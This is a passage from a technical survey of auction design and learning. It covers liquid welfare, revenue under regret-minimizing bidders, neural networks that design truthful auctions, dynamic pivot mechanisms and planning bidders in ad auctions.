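Welfare is the wrong measure when bidders have budgets, so researchers use liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to what the bidder can pay. Suppose one firm values an item at 100 but has only 10 to spend, and another values it at 30 and can pay 30. Welfare is highest if the first firm gets the item, but no auction that charges for the item can be expected to sell it to that firm. Under liquid welfare, the first firm's value counts as 10 and the second's as 30, so the best outcome gives the item to the second.

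Syrgkanis and Tardos extend their results to budgets by using this capped total as the benchmark. The argument about bidding half of one's value still works if the bidder bids half of the capped value instead, because they can always afford that bid. This result applies when bidders have a separate budget for each round. For a campaign budget that must last many rounds, Gaitonde and colleagues proved that if all bidders run dual gradient descent, expected liquid welfare is at least half the maximum, even if the bids never settle.

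For bidders with a target return, the known results concern equilibrium rather than learning. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, proved that first-price auctions in equilibrium reach at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, and that this bound cannot be improved. Suppose two auto-bidders each maximize the total value they win, without paying more than that total. The first values one ad at 10 and a second at 0.1, and its rival values only the second, at 9.9. The first can win its main ad for almost nothing and use the savings to bid 10 on the second. Its rival cannot match that bid without paying more than the ad is worth to it. Liquid welfare is then 10.1, when 19.9 was possible.

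If auto-bidders had to scale all their bids by a single factor, the first-price equilibrium would reach the maximum. The loss occurs because they can bid low where there is no competition and high elsewhere.

### Prices and who gains

The welfare proof works because the price cancels out, so the proof puts no lower limit on the price. Feldman and colleagues construct the worst case, in which two bidders with value 1 submit the same bid in each round and a coin toss decides the winner. The bid is at most x with probability 0.368/(1 − x), for x up to 0.632 (0.368 is 1/e). A bidder who switched to a fixed bid just above x would win with that probability and earn 1 − x when it won, so it would earn 0.368 on average for any x. Each bidder already earns 0.368 on average, so neither has hindsight regret.

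Welfare here is at its maximum, because a bidder with the highest value always wins. But the seller collects only 0.264, about 26% of what it would get if the bidders competed the price up to 1. Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue in a first-price auction is at least this fraction of the second-highest value in any coarse correlated equilibrium. The minimum rises to 59% with three bidders of equal value and 91% with five.

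Bidders without swap regret cannot keep prices this low. If the two bidders' lowest prices are around 0.6, one of them wins at most half of the rounds at those prices. If it had replaced its bids of 0.6 or less with 0.61, it would have won all of those rounds at almost the same price, so it has swap regret. The same reasoning applies at every price below 1. Feldman and colleagues prove that in any correlated equilibrium the winner pays at least the second-highest value.

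That result is about the long run. Ipsen and Skoulakis asked how long a seller would have to wait. They assume that bids must be multiples of 1/k and that no bidder bids above its value. If every bidder's average swap regret is at most ε, average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus both 3/k and a term proportional to εk². To prove this, they write the lowest possible revenue as the solution of a linear program and use its dual to show that this revenue can't fall below the bound.

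With the best general algorithm for swap regret, about k⁵/ε² rounds are enough to bring the second loss down to order ε. If bids go up in steps of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, this is a trillion rounds, ignoring an unknown constant. Earlier bounds grew faster than any fixed power of k. If all bidders use certain specialized algorithms, far fewer rounds are enough, about 200,000 for two bidders with the same step size and accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the paper's experiments, prices also converged faster than the bounds imply. But a seller cannot count on this convergence unless it knows that its bidders avoid swap regret, and common algorithms such as exponential weights guarantee only low hindsight regret.

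### Inferring values from bids

The low-regret assumption also helps economists infer what advertisers are willing to pay from their bids. The usual method assumes that each bid is a best response in equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) instead assumes that bidders have little hindsight regret.

They studied Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sells advertising positions by a generalized second-price auction. The auction ranks ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score and charges each advertiser, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Bidding one's true value is not always optimal in this auction.

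The method finds the values per click that would make an advertiser's actual bids reasonable. Suppose that a higher fixed bid would have brought 10 more clicks in a week for $20 more. An advertiser without hindsight regret must value a click at no more than $2, or the higher bid would have been better. If a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved $12, the value must also be at least $1.20. Allowing the advertiser up to $5 of hindsight regret widens the range to between $0.70 and $2.50. Every alternative bid adds a constraint, and the pairs of value and regret that meet all of them form the rationalizable set. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the value that made the advertiser's hindsight regret smallest as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

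The data covered one week and all the ads of nine accounts in one industry. The researchers picked accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these probably used software. They found that:

- advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred value on average;
- for almost 30% of the ads in an account, the smallest possible regret was practically zero;
- for the other 70%, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned;
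- ads with more regret had slightly lower bids relative to their values.

Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that bidding on most of these ads was still in a learning phase, which makes the long-run guarantees hard to apply. The estimates use the value that gives each advertiser the lowest regret, so if values were constant during the week, true regret was at least as large as estimated. For comparison, relative regret of 20% in a first-price auction would lower the guaranteed share of maximum welfare from 50% to 40%. A sensible bidder whose value changed during the week could also appear to have regret, and the basic guarantees assume that bidders and their values stay the same.

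Advertisers' true values are unknown, so nobody can check the 60% figure directly. One of two indirect tests is to predict future bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, did this with Bing data and found that models based on no-regret learning predicted better than models that assumed equilibrium. The predictions improved further when the models also assumed that advertisers value being visible as well as getting clicks.

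The other test uses laboratory auctions, in which the experimenter assigns the values and can compare them with the estimates. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the method to 120 bidders. It considered whole-number values from 1 to 60 and found a single value with the smallest regret for all but one bidder. Hartline reports that a later version by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti, which treats values with lower regret as more likely instead of picking only the value with the lowest regret, predicted better than classical models on several sets of experimental data.

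## Designing the auction itself with a neural network

Bidders that learn take the auction's rules as given, but a seller can use machine learning to choose the rules. One reason to do this is that Myerson's formula gives the highest-revenue auction only for a single item, and nobody has found an equivalent for several items.

### Why two items are harder than one

Suppose a seller has two items and one buyer, whose values for the items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Selling each item at Myerson's price of 0.5 earns 0.5 in total on average. Selling them only as a pair for 0.82 earns 0.544. The best rule, which the economists Manelli and Vincent found in 2006, offers either item for 0.67 or both for 0.86, and earns 0.549.

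When one item is for sale, a buyer can misreport only one number, but with two items it can understate either value, or both by different amounts, and the designer does not know in advance which of these lies will limit the prices. With two items and two bidders, even the case of uniform values is unsolved. According to *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), the only exact solution for several bidders and several items covers two items whose values can each take two levels.

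Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have tried to solve such problems as linear programs. They allow only a few possible values per item and include one constraint for every lie each bidder could tell. Dütting and colleagues ran this method for two bidders, three items and five possible values per item. The program had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. Ten possible values per item would have increased the number of value combinations from about 16,000 to a million.

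### The learning problem

RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the table of outcomes with two neural networks that each take all the bids as input.

- **The allocation network** outputs, for each item, the probability that each bidder receives it. A dummy bidder takes the remaining probability, so the seller can keep an item but can never sell it twice.
- **The payment network** outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of the value it reported for what it receives, so an honest bidder never pays more than its expected value.

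The designer trains the network to maximize average revenue when all bidders report honestly, subject to the constraint that every bidder's expected misreport regret is zero. This constraint makes it reasonable to assume honest reports and spares the designer from computing how bidders would bid in equilibrium.

A one-bidder example shows what happens without the constraint. The bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rule always gives it the item and charges 90% of its report. If the bidder reports honestly, the rule earns 0.45 on average. But a bidder with value v could report zero and get the item for free, gaining 0.9v over honest reporting, or 0.45 on average. The rule earns nothing once the bidder notices this. A posted price of 0.5 sells half the time and earns 0.25 on average. Its misreport regret is zero, because a false report can change the outcome only by making the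 bidder buy at a loss or miss a purchase it wanted. By Myerson's theorem, no truthful rule earns more.

### How RegretNet trains

RegretNet trains on value profiles, each of which lists one possible value for every bidder and item. The computer draws 640,000 of them from the distribution that the seller believes in, then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 profiles.
2. For each bidder in each profile, search for the best lie. Start from some false report and move it 25 times in the direction that raises the bidder's surplus, while the other bidders stay honest.
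3. Compute each bidder's average gain from its best lie, R_i, and adjust the networks to increase revenue − the sum of λ_i × R_i − (ρ/2) × (the sum of R_i)².
4. After every 100 batches, raise each multiplier λ_i by ρ × R_i.

Under the 90% rule, a bidder who reports r gets a surplus of v − 0.9r, so each move lowers the report. With the step size of 0.1 that Dütting and colleagues used, a report starting at 0.8 reaches zero after nine moves.

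The score in step 3 is an augmented Lagrangian. It has a linear penalty, whose multiplier λ grows as long as bidders can gain by lying, and a quadratic penalty, which weighs heavily on large violations from the start. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0, the 90% rule scores 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, which is better than the posted price's 0.25. One update raises λ to 0.45, which lowers the 90% rule's score to 0.15. The posted price still scores 0.25 because it has no misreport regret. In larger auctions too, revenue rises first during training and misreport regret falls later. Training is not guaranteed to find the best auction, since the problem has many local optima.

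The starting values of λ and ρ, and how fast ρ grows, determine how much misreport regret remains, and they need retuning for each kind of auction. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) instead let the designer set a budget, the largest misreport regret the seller will accept as a share of revenue. One multiplier rises when the network exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. The budget starts loose and tightens during training, because a strict budget early on can trap the network in a solution with low revenue. Their network, RegretFormer, also uses attention layers, the main component of Transformers, so one network can handle auctions of different sizes. At the same budget, its auctions consistently earned more revenue than RegretNet's.

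### Comparison with known optimal auctions

Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on five problems with one buyer and two items, for which economists had already found the best auction.

| Buyer's values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0 to 1, wants both items | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Uniform 4 to 16 and 4 to 7, wants both | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Uniform on a triangle, wants both | 0.388 | 0.392 |
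| Uniform 0 to 1, wants only one | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Uniform 2 to 3, wants only one | 2.137 | 2.137 |

Average misreport regret was below 0.001 in every case, and the learned rules sold the items in nearly the same circumstances as the optimal rules. In two rows, RegretNet earned slightly more than the optimum, which is possible only because it is not exactly truthful.

For two bidders and two items with uniform values, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction that earlier computer searches had found. With five bidders and ten items, training took less than 13 hours, and the learned auction earned more than either separate Myerson auctions for each item or a single Myerson auction for all ten as a bundle.

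These comparisons rely on a computer finding the bidders' most profitable lies, and it can miss some. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists underestimating misreport regret, the amount a bidder could gain by lying, as the typical failure of this method.

### Menus for one buyer

Other researchers avoid the problem by building networks that represent a truthful auction for any parameter values. They can then train the networks to maximize revenue alone, without searching for false bids that would benefit a bidder.

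RochetNet, also by Dütting and colleagues, does this for a single buyer. The network is a menu, and each entry lists the probability of receiving each item and a price. The buyer reports its values, and the software picks the entry that gives the highest surplus based on them, or gives the buyer nothing at no charge if every entry would lose money. An honest buyer gets its favorite entry, and lying can't get it a better one because the menu doesn't depend on the report.

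The buyer's surplus is the largest of several linear functions of its values v, each of the form w·v − t, where w holds the probabilities in an entry and t is its price. Training adjusts every w and t. The choice of an entry is all or nothing, which would give the training algorithm no smooth slope to follow, so during training the software uses a weighted mix of entries that strongly favors the best one.

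RochetNet loses almost no revenue by using a menu, because every truthful rule for one buyer is equivalent to a menu. With 1,000 menu entries, it came within 0.002 of the optimum on all five problems in the table, and each run took less than ten minutes. For one buyer and ten items it earned 3.459, almost the same as RegretNet's 3.461. Selling all ten items together at a single price earned 3.457, while pricing them separately earned only 2.495. RochetNet does not extend directly to several buyers, because buyers choosing from separate menus might pick the same item.

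### Affine maximizers

Affine maximizer auctions handle several bidders by generalizing the VCG mechanism. The designer sets three things before seeing any bids: a list of possible allocations, a weight w_i for each bidder, and a bonus for each allocation, called a boost. The auction then works as follows:

1. For each allocation, multiply each bidder's reported value by its weight, add up the results and add the boost.
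2. Choose the allocation with the highest total.
3. Charge bidder i the amount by which its presence lowers the rest of the total (the other bidders' weighted values plus the boost), divided by w_i.

With one item, equal weights and a boost of 0.5 for the seller keeping the item, this is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. If two bidders value the item at 0.8 and 0.3, the first wins and pays 0.5, because without that bidder the best total would have been the 0.5 for the seller keeping the item.

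Bidder i's surplus, its value minus its payment, is the total of the chosen allocation minus the best total without bidder i, all divided by w_i. Bidder i cannot influence the second total, and the auction already maximizes the first when bidder i is honest. Lying therefore cannot increase bidder i's surplus, so the auction is truthful.

*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) introduces AMenuNet, a transformer that generates the allocations, weights and boosts from descriptions of the bidders and items. Some truthful auctions are not affine maximizers, so this approach may miss the best one. Wang and colleagues found cases where AMenuNet sells a bidder nothing, while a more flexible truthful auction sells that bidder an item at the same values.

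### GemNet

GemNet extends RochetNet's menus to several bidders. A network computes each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids, and each bidder gets the entry it likes best. The second-price auction has this form, because each bidder can buy the item at the highest rival bid. Bidders cannot change their own menus, so bidding truthfully is again optimal. In principle, every truthful auction can be written this way, so a large enough network could represent the best one.

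However, two bidders may want the same item. Suppose a network has learned to offer each of two bidders the item at 90% of the other's bid. If A's value is 0.45 and B's is 0.48, A faces a price of 0.432 and B a price of 0.405, so both want to buy. Giving the item to one of them at random, or reducing both allocations, would make a bidder's outcome depend on its own report in a new way, and bidders could again gain by lying.

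GemNet penalizes such conflicts during training and removes the remaining ones afterwards by changing prices. In the example, A bids 0.45 and would buy whenever B's bid is at most 0.5, so B's price has to rise from 0.405 to just above 0.5. B then buys only when A would not, and B's price still depends only on A's bid.

For larger auctions, an optimization program finds the smallest price changes that remove every conflict on a grid of possible values. A safety margin, based on a limit on how fast the network's output can change, covers the values between grid points. A solution always exists, because in the worst case the program can raise every price beyond what a bidder would pay.

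The price changes and margins reduce revenue somewhat, and the computation is heavy. For two bidders and two items, the simplest version would require solving 10,000 programs that take about 2.7 hours each. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 3,527 programs that take about a second each, mainly by skipping cases where the trained menus already worked. The number of programs still grows exponentially with bidders and items.

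The table shows average revenue in their experiments, with values uniform between 0 and 1.

| Bidders and items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | Trained with a misreport penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 and 5 | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |

The last column is the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, and those auctions are not exactly truthful.

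### A ceiling on revenue

GemNet's revenue is a lower limit on what the best truthful auction can earn. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) computes an upper limit, using the same kind of argument that justifies the pacing formula. In a truthful auction, honesty gives a bidder at least as much surplus as any lie, so the first surplus minus the second is never negative. Multiplying each of these differences by a number that is zero or more and adding the results to revenue therefore gives a total at least as high as the revenue alone. The highest total that any auction could reach, truthful or not, is an upper limit on the revenue of every truthful auction.

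Most choices of multipliers give a ceiling of infinity, because an auction could raise the total without limit by raising payments. The payments cancel only if the multipliers balance at every possible set of values. Each bidder then has a virtual value for each item, as in Myerson's analysis, and the ceiling is the sum over items of the highest virtual value for each item, counted as zero if none is positive. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the multipliers and built the balance condition into its structure. A badly trained network therefore gives a ceiling that is higher than necessary but still valid.

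For two bidders and two items with uniform values, no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892. GemNet earned 0.876 in this comparison, which is within 1.8% of the best possible revenue. The penalty-trained auction's figure of 0.908 is above the ceiling, so no truthful auction could achieve it. For three bidders and two items, the ceiling is 1.120 and GemNet earned 1.079, a gap of 3.7%. In both cases the true optimum lies between GemNet's revenue and the ceiling, which fell steadily as the researchers refined their grid of values. The certified ceilings are for uniform values. For other distributions, the method needs a correction that is large unless the grid is very fine.

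### Bundles

In a combinatorial auction, the value of a bundle to a bidder can differ from the sum of its items' values. A truck, for example, is worthless without fuel. With five items, each bidder has 31 possible bundles to value. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) mentions recent work that extends truthful menus to large sets of bundles.

In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) instead train networks with a penalty on misreport regret. Their best network, CAGraph, treats each pair of a bidder and a bundle as a point in a graph and connects pairs that cannot both win. With two dissimilar bidders and five items, it earned revenue of 12.12, against 6.99 for VCG and 11.14 for the best exactly truthful auction in the comparison.

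CAGraph's results for simpler auctions are a reason for caution. With two bidders, two items and additive uniform values, it earned 1.111 with a measured misreport regret of 0.008. That revenue is 25% above the ceiling of 0.892 for truthful auctions, so the auction cannot be truthful. A seller should not expect to collect 1.111 from bidders who look for profitable ways to misreport their values.

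Bundles also create a problem with lotteries. Suppose three bidders each want a different pair of three items, and the network gives each bidder its pair with probability one half. No lottery can do this, even though each item's total probability is exactly 1. Any two of the pairs share an item, so the seller can serve only one bidder at a time, and the three bidders' probabilities can add up to at most 1, not 1.5. Pham and colleagues approximate such allocations with a lottery over feasible ones. In a simulated sale of four takeoff and landing slots at Washington National Airport to four airlines, one version earned $536,300 on average, 284% more than VCG. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the auction remains nearly truthful after this approximation.

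### Correlated values

Most of these experiments assume that bidders' values are independent. If values are correlated, the seller can use each bidder's report to set prices for the others, which affine maximizers do poorly.

*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one item and two bidders, A and B, whose values always add up to 1. If B reports 0.3, A's value must be 0.7, so the seller can charge A 0.7. The price to A should therefore fall as B's report rises, but in an affine maximizer with a fixed list of allocations it can only rise or stay the same. A second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 earns 0.5, while charging the winner its full value earns 0.75 on average.

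Their remedy is to charge each bidder an extra amount that depends only on the others' reports. In the example, when B reports less than 0.5, A pays the reserve of 0.5 plus the difference between 0.5 and B's report. If B reports 0.3, A pays 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The auction stays truthful because A cannot affect its own extra charge.

However, the extra charge can exceed what a bidder gains from the auction. Training penalizes such cases, and any bidder who would still make a loss can withdraw and pay nothing. Honesty remains optimal because a report that gives the highest surplus still does so after losses are replaced with zero. With two bidders, five items and strong negative correlation, the auction earned 2.27 after withdrawals, compared with 1.88 for an ordinary affine maximizer. With five bidders, five items and weak correlation, the gain was less than 1%.

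*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports a similar advantage over standard auctions. Its learned auctions fell short of an upper limit on revenue by 0.67% on average, compared with 5.1% for an auction with the best reserve price in which winners pay the highest losing bid.

### Advertising feeds

A social media feed mixes ads with ordinary posts, and the number of clicks an ad gets depends on what surrounds it. Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026), in *MIRT*, give the example of an ad for outdoor equipment that does well just below a friend's post about hiking. If the advertiser raises its bid, the platform may move the ad up the page, away from that post, where it may get fewer clicks. An auction in which a higher bid can bring fewer clicks cannot be truthful.

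Running VCG over all possible feeds would solve this but is infeasible. Choosing 3 ads out of 10 and 7 posts out of 20, then arranging them in any order, gives about 34 trillion feeds. The paper's system, MIRT, uses a transformer to propose a short list of feeds without seeing the bids. The auction then picks the feed on the list with the highest welfare, counting both the advertisers' reported values and the value of ordinary posts, and charges VCG payments based on the same list. As with an affine maximizer, this is truthful because no bidder can change the list.

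The loss comes from good feeds missing from the list. To limit it, Elahi and colleagues reward the transformer for the best feed on the whole list, averaged over many possible bids, so that it learns to propose feeds that suit different bids. In simulations, MIRT achieved higher welfare than earlier learned feed auctions, which were trained with a penalty on misreport regret. In those auctions, an advertiser could gain more than 10% of its surplus by lying. MIRT maximizes welfare, so its results do not show how much revenue a truthful feed auction could earn.

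### What learned auctions assume

All the methods that maximize revenue need a distribution of values to train on. Like Myerson, most researchers assume the seller knows this distribution. A real seller has to estimate it from past bids, which reveal values directly only if the earlier auctions were truthful.

The distribution of bidders' values must also stay the same after training. Suppose a seller has learned a posted price of 0.5 and the buyer's value then becomes uniform between 0 and 2. The old price earns 0.375 on average, while a price of 1 would earn 0.5. The seller loses revenue, but the buyer still has no reason to lie. Menus, affine maximizers and GemNet also remain truthful when the distribution changes. A penalty-trained auction can lose revenue and also give bidders more reason to lie, because training limits misreport regret only on average over the old distribution. Dütting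 and colleagues prove that low misreport regret in training carries over to new bidders if their values come from the same distribution.

These designs assume, as truthful auctions usually do, that bidders report honestly when honesty is best and care only about their surplus in the current auction. A menu computed by a neural network is harder to understand than a second-price auction, where people already make mistakes. A bidder who expects the seller to retrain the auction on today's bids may also gain by lying now, even if each auction is exactly truthful on its own.

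## Whether the bidder or the auction should plan for changing preferences

In a truthful auction a bidder need not think about its rivals, but it may still have to think about later auctions. If a win today lowers the value of the next win, or teaches the bidder what the item is worth, either the bidder or the auction has to plan ahead. Economists have designed auctions in which the seller's software does the planning, using reports from the bidders. Most researchers in online advertising keep the auction rules unchanged and have each bidder plan its own bids.

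### A machine for rent on two days

Suppose a seller rents out one machine, today and again tomorrow, and two firms want it.

- Firm A has one large job. A day on the machine is worth 10 to it, today or tomorrow, but a second day is worth only 2.
- Firm B has a stream of orders. The machine is worth 8 to it today. Tomorrow it will be worth 4 or 12, with equal probability, and B finds out which overnight.

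If the seller gives the machine each day to the firm that values it most that day, A gets it today and B tomorrow, for average welfare of 10 + 8 = 18. Giving it to B today raises average welfare to 19. B gets 8 today, and tomorrow the machine is worth 10 to A or, if B's orders pick up, 12 to B, an average of 11.

Two second-price auctions would not produce this outcome, even if both firms planned perfectly. Tomorrow both firms bid their values, because nothing follows. Their average surplus tomorrow depends on who wins today:

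| Winner today | A's surplus tomorrow | B's surplus tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 |

A would gain 10 from winning today but lose 3 tomorrow, so it bids 7. B would gain 8 but lose 5, so it bids 3. A wins and pays 3, and welfare is 18. B bids low today because A will hardly compete tomorrow once its job is done, so B can get the machine for 2. That low price helps B at the seller's expense and adds nothing to welfare.

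### Paying for the loss to others, now and later

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, showed how a seller can achieve the best plan. Their auction repeats three steps in every period:

1. Each bidder reports its current state, meaning what each allocation is worth to it now and what it knows about its later values.
2. The seller's software finds the plan with the highest expected total value for all bidders, and carries out the first step of that plan.
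3. Each bidder pays for the loss that its presence today causes the others, now and later.

Bidder i pays W − x − W′. Here W is the most that the other bidders could expect to get from today on if i were absent, x is what they get today under the chosen allocation, and W′ is the most they could expect from tomorrow on without i, given that allocation.

In the example, the plan gives the machine to B today. Without B, A would have it on both days, so W = 12. With B there, A gets nothing today (x = 0) and could get 10 tomorrow (W′ = 10). B pays 12 − 0 − 10 = 2, which is the 10 A loses today minus the 8 it gains tomorrow. A pays nothing, since B would have had the machine today anyway. Tomorrow is the last day, so the rule becomes an ordinary second-price auction. A wins and pays 4 if B's value is 4, and B wins and pays 10 if its value is 12.

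B earns 6 today and 1 tomorrow on average. The total, 7, is welfare with B (19) minus welfare without it (12). A earns 3, which is 19 minus the 16 that B could achieve alone. As in the VCG mechanism, each bidder's total surplus is welfare minus a number it cannot influence, so it gains nothing by lying. If A claimed that the machine was worth 20 to it today, it would win, pay 8 and earn 2 instead of 3. If B claimed to have no use for the machine today, hoping for a low price tomorrow, it would earn 6 instead of 7.

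The price can be far below the highest rival's value when winning only delays the other bidders. Suppose two firms each have one task for a shared facility, worth 10 and 8, and a task loses 10% of its value for each period it waits. The first firm pays 0.8, the value the second firm loses by waiting one period. In a single auction, the first firm would pay 8.

Bidders who learn by winning also need a plan. Parkes and colleagues imagine two hockey fans competing for a ticket to each of many games. One has liked 55 of 100 games and the other 2 of 4, so they expect values of 0.55 and 0.5 from the next game. If both bid these amounts in second-price auctions, the second fan will probably lose every time. Even if she would enjoy, say, 80% of games, she would never find out. The best plan may give her the ticket because of what she could learn. With only two bidders, the dynamic pivot price is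 the rival's current expected value, so she pays 0.55 for a game from which she expects 0.5. With more bidders, the price exceeds the highest rival's expected value, because without her the ticket could have gone to one of the others, and later tickets to another if that fan disliked the game.

The guarantee that honesty is best is somewhat weaker in this mechanism than in a single second-price auction. Reporting honestly is a bidder's best choice whatever the others' current states are, as long as the others are honest too, but the bidder may later learn something that makes it wish it had reported differently. Still, no bidder expects to gain by dropping out, and the seller only has to commit to today's payments. Bergemann and Välimäki also prove that, if bidders' preferences can vary widely enough, no other efficient mechanism has these properties while charging or paying nothing to bidders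 who no longer affect the allocation.

### Bidders who arrive and leave

A simpler mechanism is enough when each bidder's value is fixed and only the set of bidders changes. Parkes and Singh, in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, treat the seller's problem as a Markov decision process. The state is the history of reports and decisions, the actions are the possible allocations, and the reward is the value bidders get from them. Each bidder reports once, on arrival, how much it values each sequence of allocations and when it will leave. It pays its reported value for what it receives, minus the amount by which its arrival raised the expected total value.

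Parkes and colleagues describe a case with two tickets to one game, one sold on Monday and one on Tuesday. Two fans, who value a ticket at $1,000 and $900, arrive on Monday. A third will arrive on Tuesday with a value between $300 and $600, with every amount equally likely. In two separate second-price auctions, the first fan would pay $900 on Monday if both bid honestly, so she would do better to wait until Tuesday. Under Parkes and Singh's rule, the first two fans get the tickets. The first fan's arrival raises the expected total value from $1,350 to $1,900. She therefore pays $1,000 − $550 = $450, which is the average value of the third fan, who would otherwise have had a ticket.

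This payment makes honesty an equilibrium only if the seller's model is correct and the other bidders are honest. If the third fan always bid $300, the first could pay less by pretending to arrive on Tuesday. The software must also be able to postpone a decision, because otherwise a patient bidder can gain by reporting late to force a delay whenever postponing would be better.

### Why an approximate plan invites lying

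The seller's planning problem grows quickly with the number of bidders. With 20 bidders who can each be in one of ten states, there are 10^20 combinations, and in general the software has to plan for each one. When only the winner's state changes, as with the hockey fans, the software can instead compute a score for each bidder separately and pick the highest. Parkes and colleagues warn that in many other settings the best plan is too hard to compute, and that using an approximate plan instead destroys the incentive to be honest.

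The example of the two firms shows why. If the software chose today's winner by today's values alone but still charged the payments described above, A would win, pay 8 and earn 2. It could earn 3 by understating its value so that B won. B would earn 6 by being honest and 7 by overstating its value. Each firm's surplus rises with total welfare, so any firm that sees a better plan than the software's has a reason to lie to get that plan chosen.

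### When the seller has to learn the model

Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everybody knows how values evolve after each allocation. Parkes and colleagues have each bidder supply a model of its own state, but the bidder may not have such a model. Leon and Etesami (2025) drop both requirements in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*. Their seller starts out knowing only the possible states of the market and the possible allocations. After each round, every bidder reports how much value it received, and the seller's algorithm learns from these reports.

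The algorithm works in episodes of increasing length. Each episode starts with free rounds, in which the market settles under the new allocation policy, followed by rounds in which bidders pay. At the end of each episode, the algorithm updates its estimates and solves one linear program for the allocation policy and one for each bidder's payment. The payments are harder because each depends on how well the others would do without that bidder, in a market that the seller never runs. The algorithm therefore tries every allocation in every state with at least a small probability. This also limits how far a dishonest bidder can steer the learning.

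If all bidders are honest and the seller knows the number of rounds T in advance, the total welfare loss compared with a seller who knew the model grows at most like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 times as many rounds, the bound on the loss per round is about a tenth as high. Similar bounds hold for the seller's revenue and the bidders' surplus. In the long run, a bidder cannot gain on average by lying, and an honest bidder does not lose money on average.

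The guarantees depend on conditions that exclude several of the cases that make planning necessary:

- **The seller sees the state.** Each bidder's value depends on a market state that the seller observes. In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, the bidders observe their own states privately.
- **Any state can follow any other.** Whatever the allocation, every state must be reachable in a single step with at least some minimum probability. A firm that needs one machine violates this condition, because once it has bought the machine it never returns to needing one.
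- **Rivals bid in a fixed way.** The result on lying holds only if the other bidders' reports follow a distribution that depends on the state and the allocation and never changes over time. Rivals that are learning how to report do not behave like this.

The bound also grows as the minimum probability in the second condition shrinks. With 1,000 states, that probability can't exceed one in 1,000.

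### Leaving the plan to the bidder

A bidder that plans can take part in an ordinary auction and only has to model itself and the prices it faces. In a second-price auction, its best bid is the item's immediate value, plus its expected future surplus after a win, minus its expected future surplus after a loss. The budget MDP has the same structure, but it links auctions through unspent money instead of a state that summarizes past wins.

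Patard and colleagues tested how well software can find such bids. In their main scenario, one advertiser bids in second-price auctions to show ads to one person, and the highest rival bid in each auction is drawn independently from the same distribution. Auctions occur once per unit of time on average. Showing two ads close together tires the person for the rest of the campaign. The chance that any later ad leads to a sale falls by about a third if the two ads are one time unit apart, and by less than 5% if they are three units apart. Sales arrive after a delay, and the campaign ends at a random time.

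The method that did best plans afresh before each bid, an approach engineers call model predictive control:

1. A small neural network estimates the immediate value of the ad.
2. The software considers ten bids, from 10% to 100% of that value.
3. For each bid it simulates 60 possible futures, up to 35 time units ahead, in which all later bids are 40% of the immediate value.
4. It submits the bid with the highest average profit, then starts again at the next auction.

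Patard and colleagues compared this planner with simpler rules and with three general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They scored each method by its average profit over 1,000 test campaigns, which had a mean of 47.7 auctions each.

| Bidder | Score |
|---|---|
| Planner | 4.33 |
| 40% of the estimated immediate value | 3.68 |
| PPO | 2.97 |
| Full immediate value, known exactly | 2.82 |
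| TD3 | 2.01 |
| The same bid every time | 1.03 |
| SAC | 0.71 |

Bidding the full immediate value is the best choice in a single second-price auction, but in Patard and colleagues' tests it earned 35% less than the planner. A bidder that multiplied its estimates by 0.4 recovered more than half of the difference without any planning. They chose this factor using the test campaigns, which slightly favors the rule.

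PPO's score averages three training runs that differed only in their random starting point and scored 3.52, 3.53 and 1.84. One of the three TD3 runs learned never to bid. SAC won many cheap auctions and kept the person tired of the ads. The delay between an ad and a sale caused part of the difficulty. When sales came immediately after the ad, PPO scored 4.07, ahead of the scaled-down bid at 3.82 but still behind the planner at 4.41.

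### The planner's advantage

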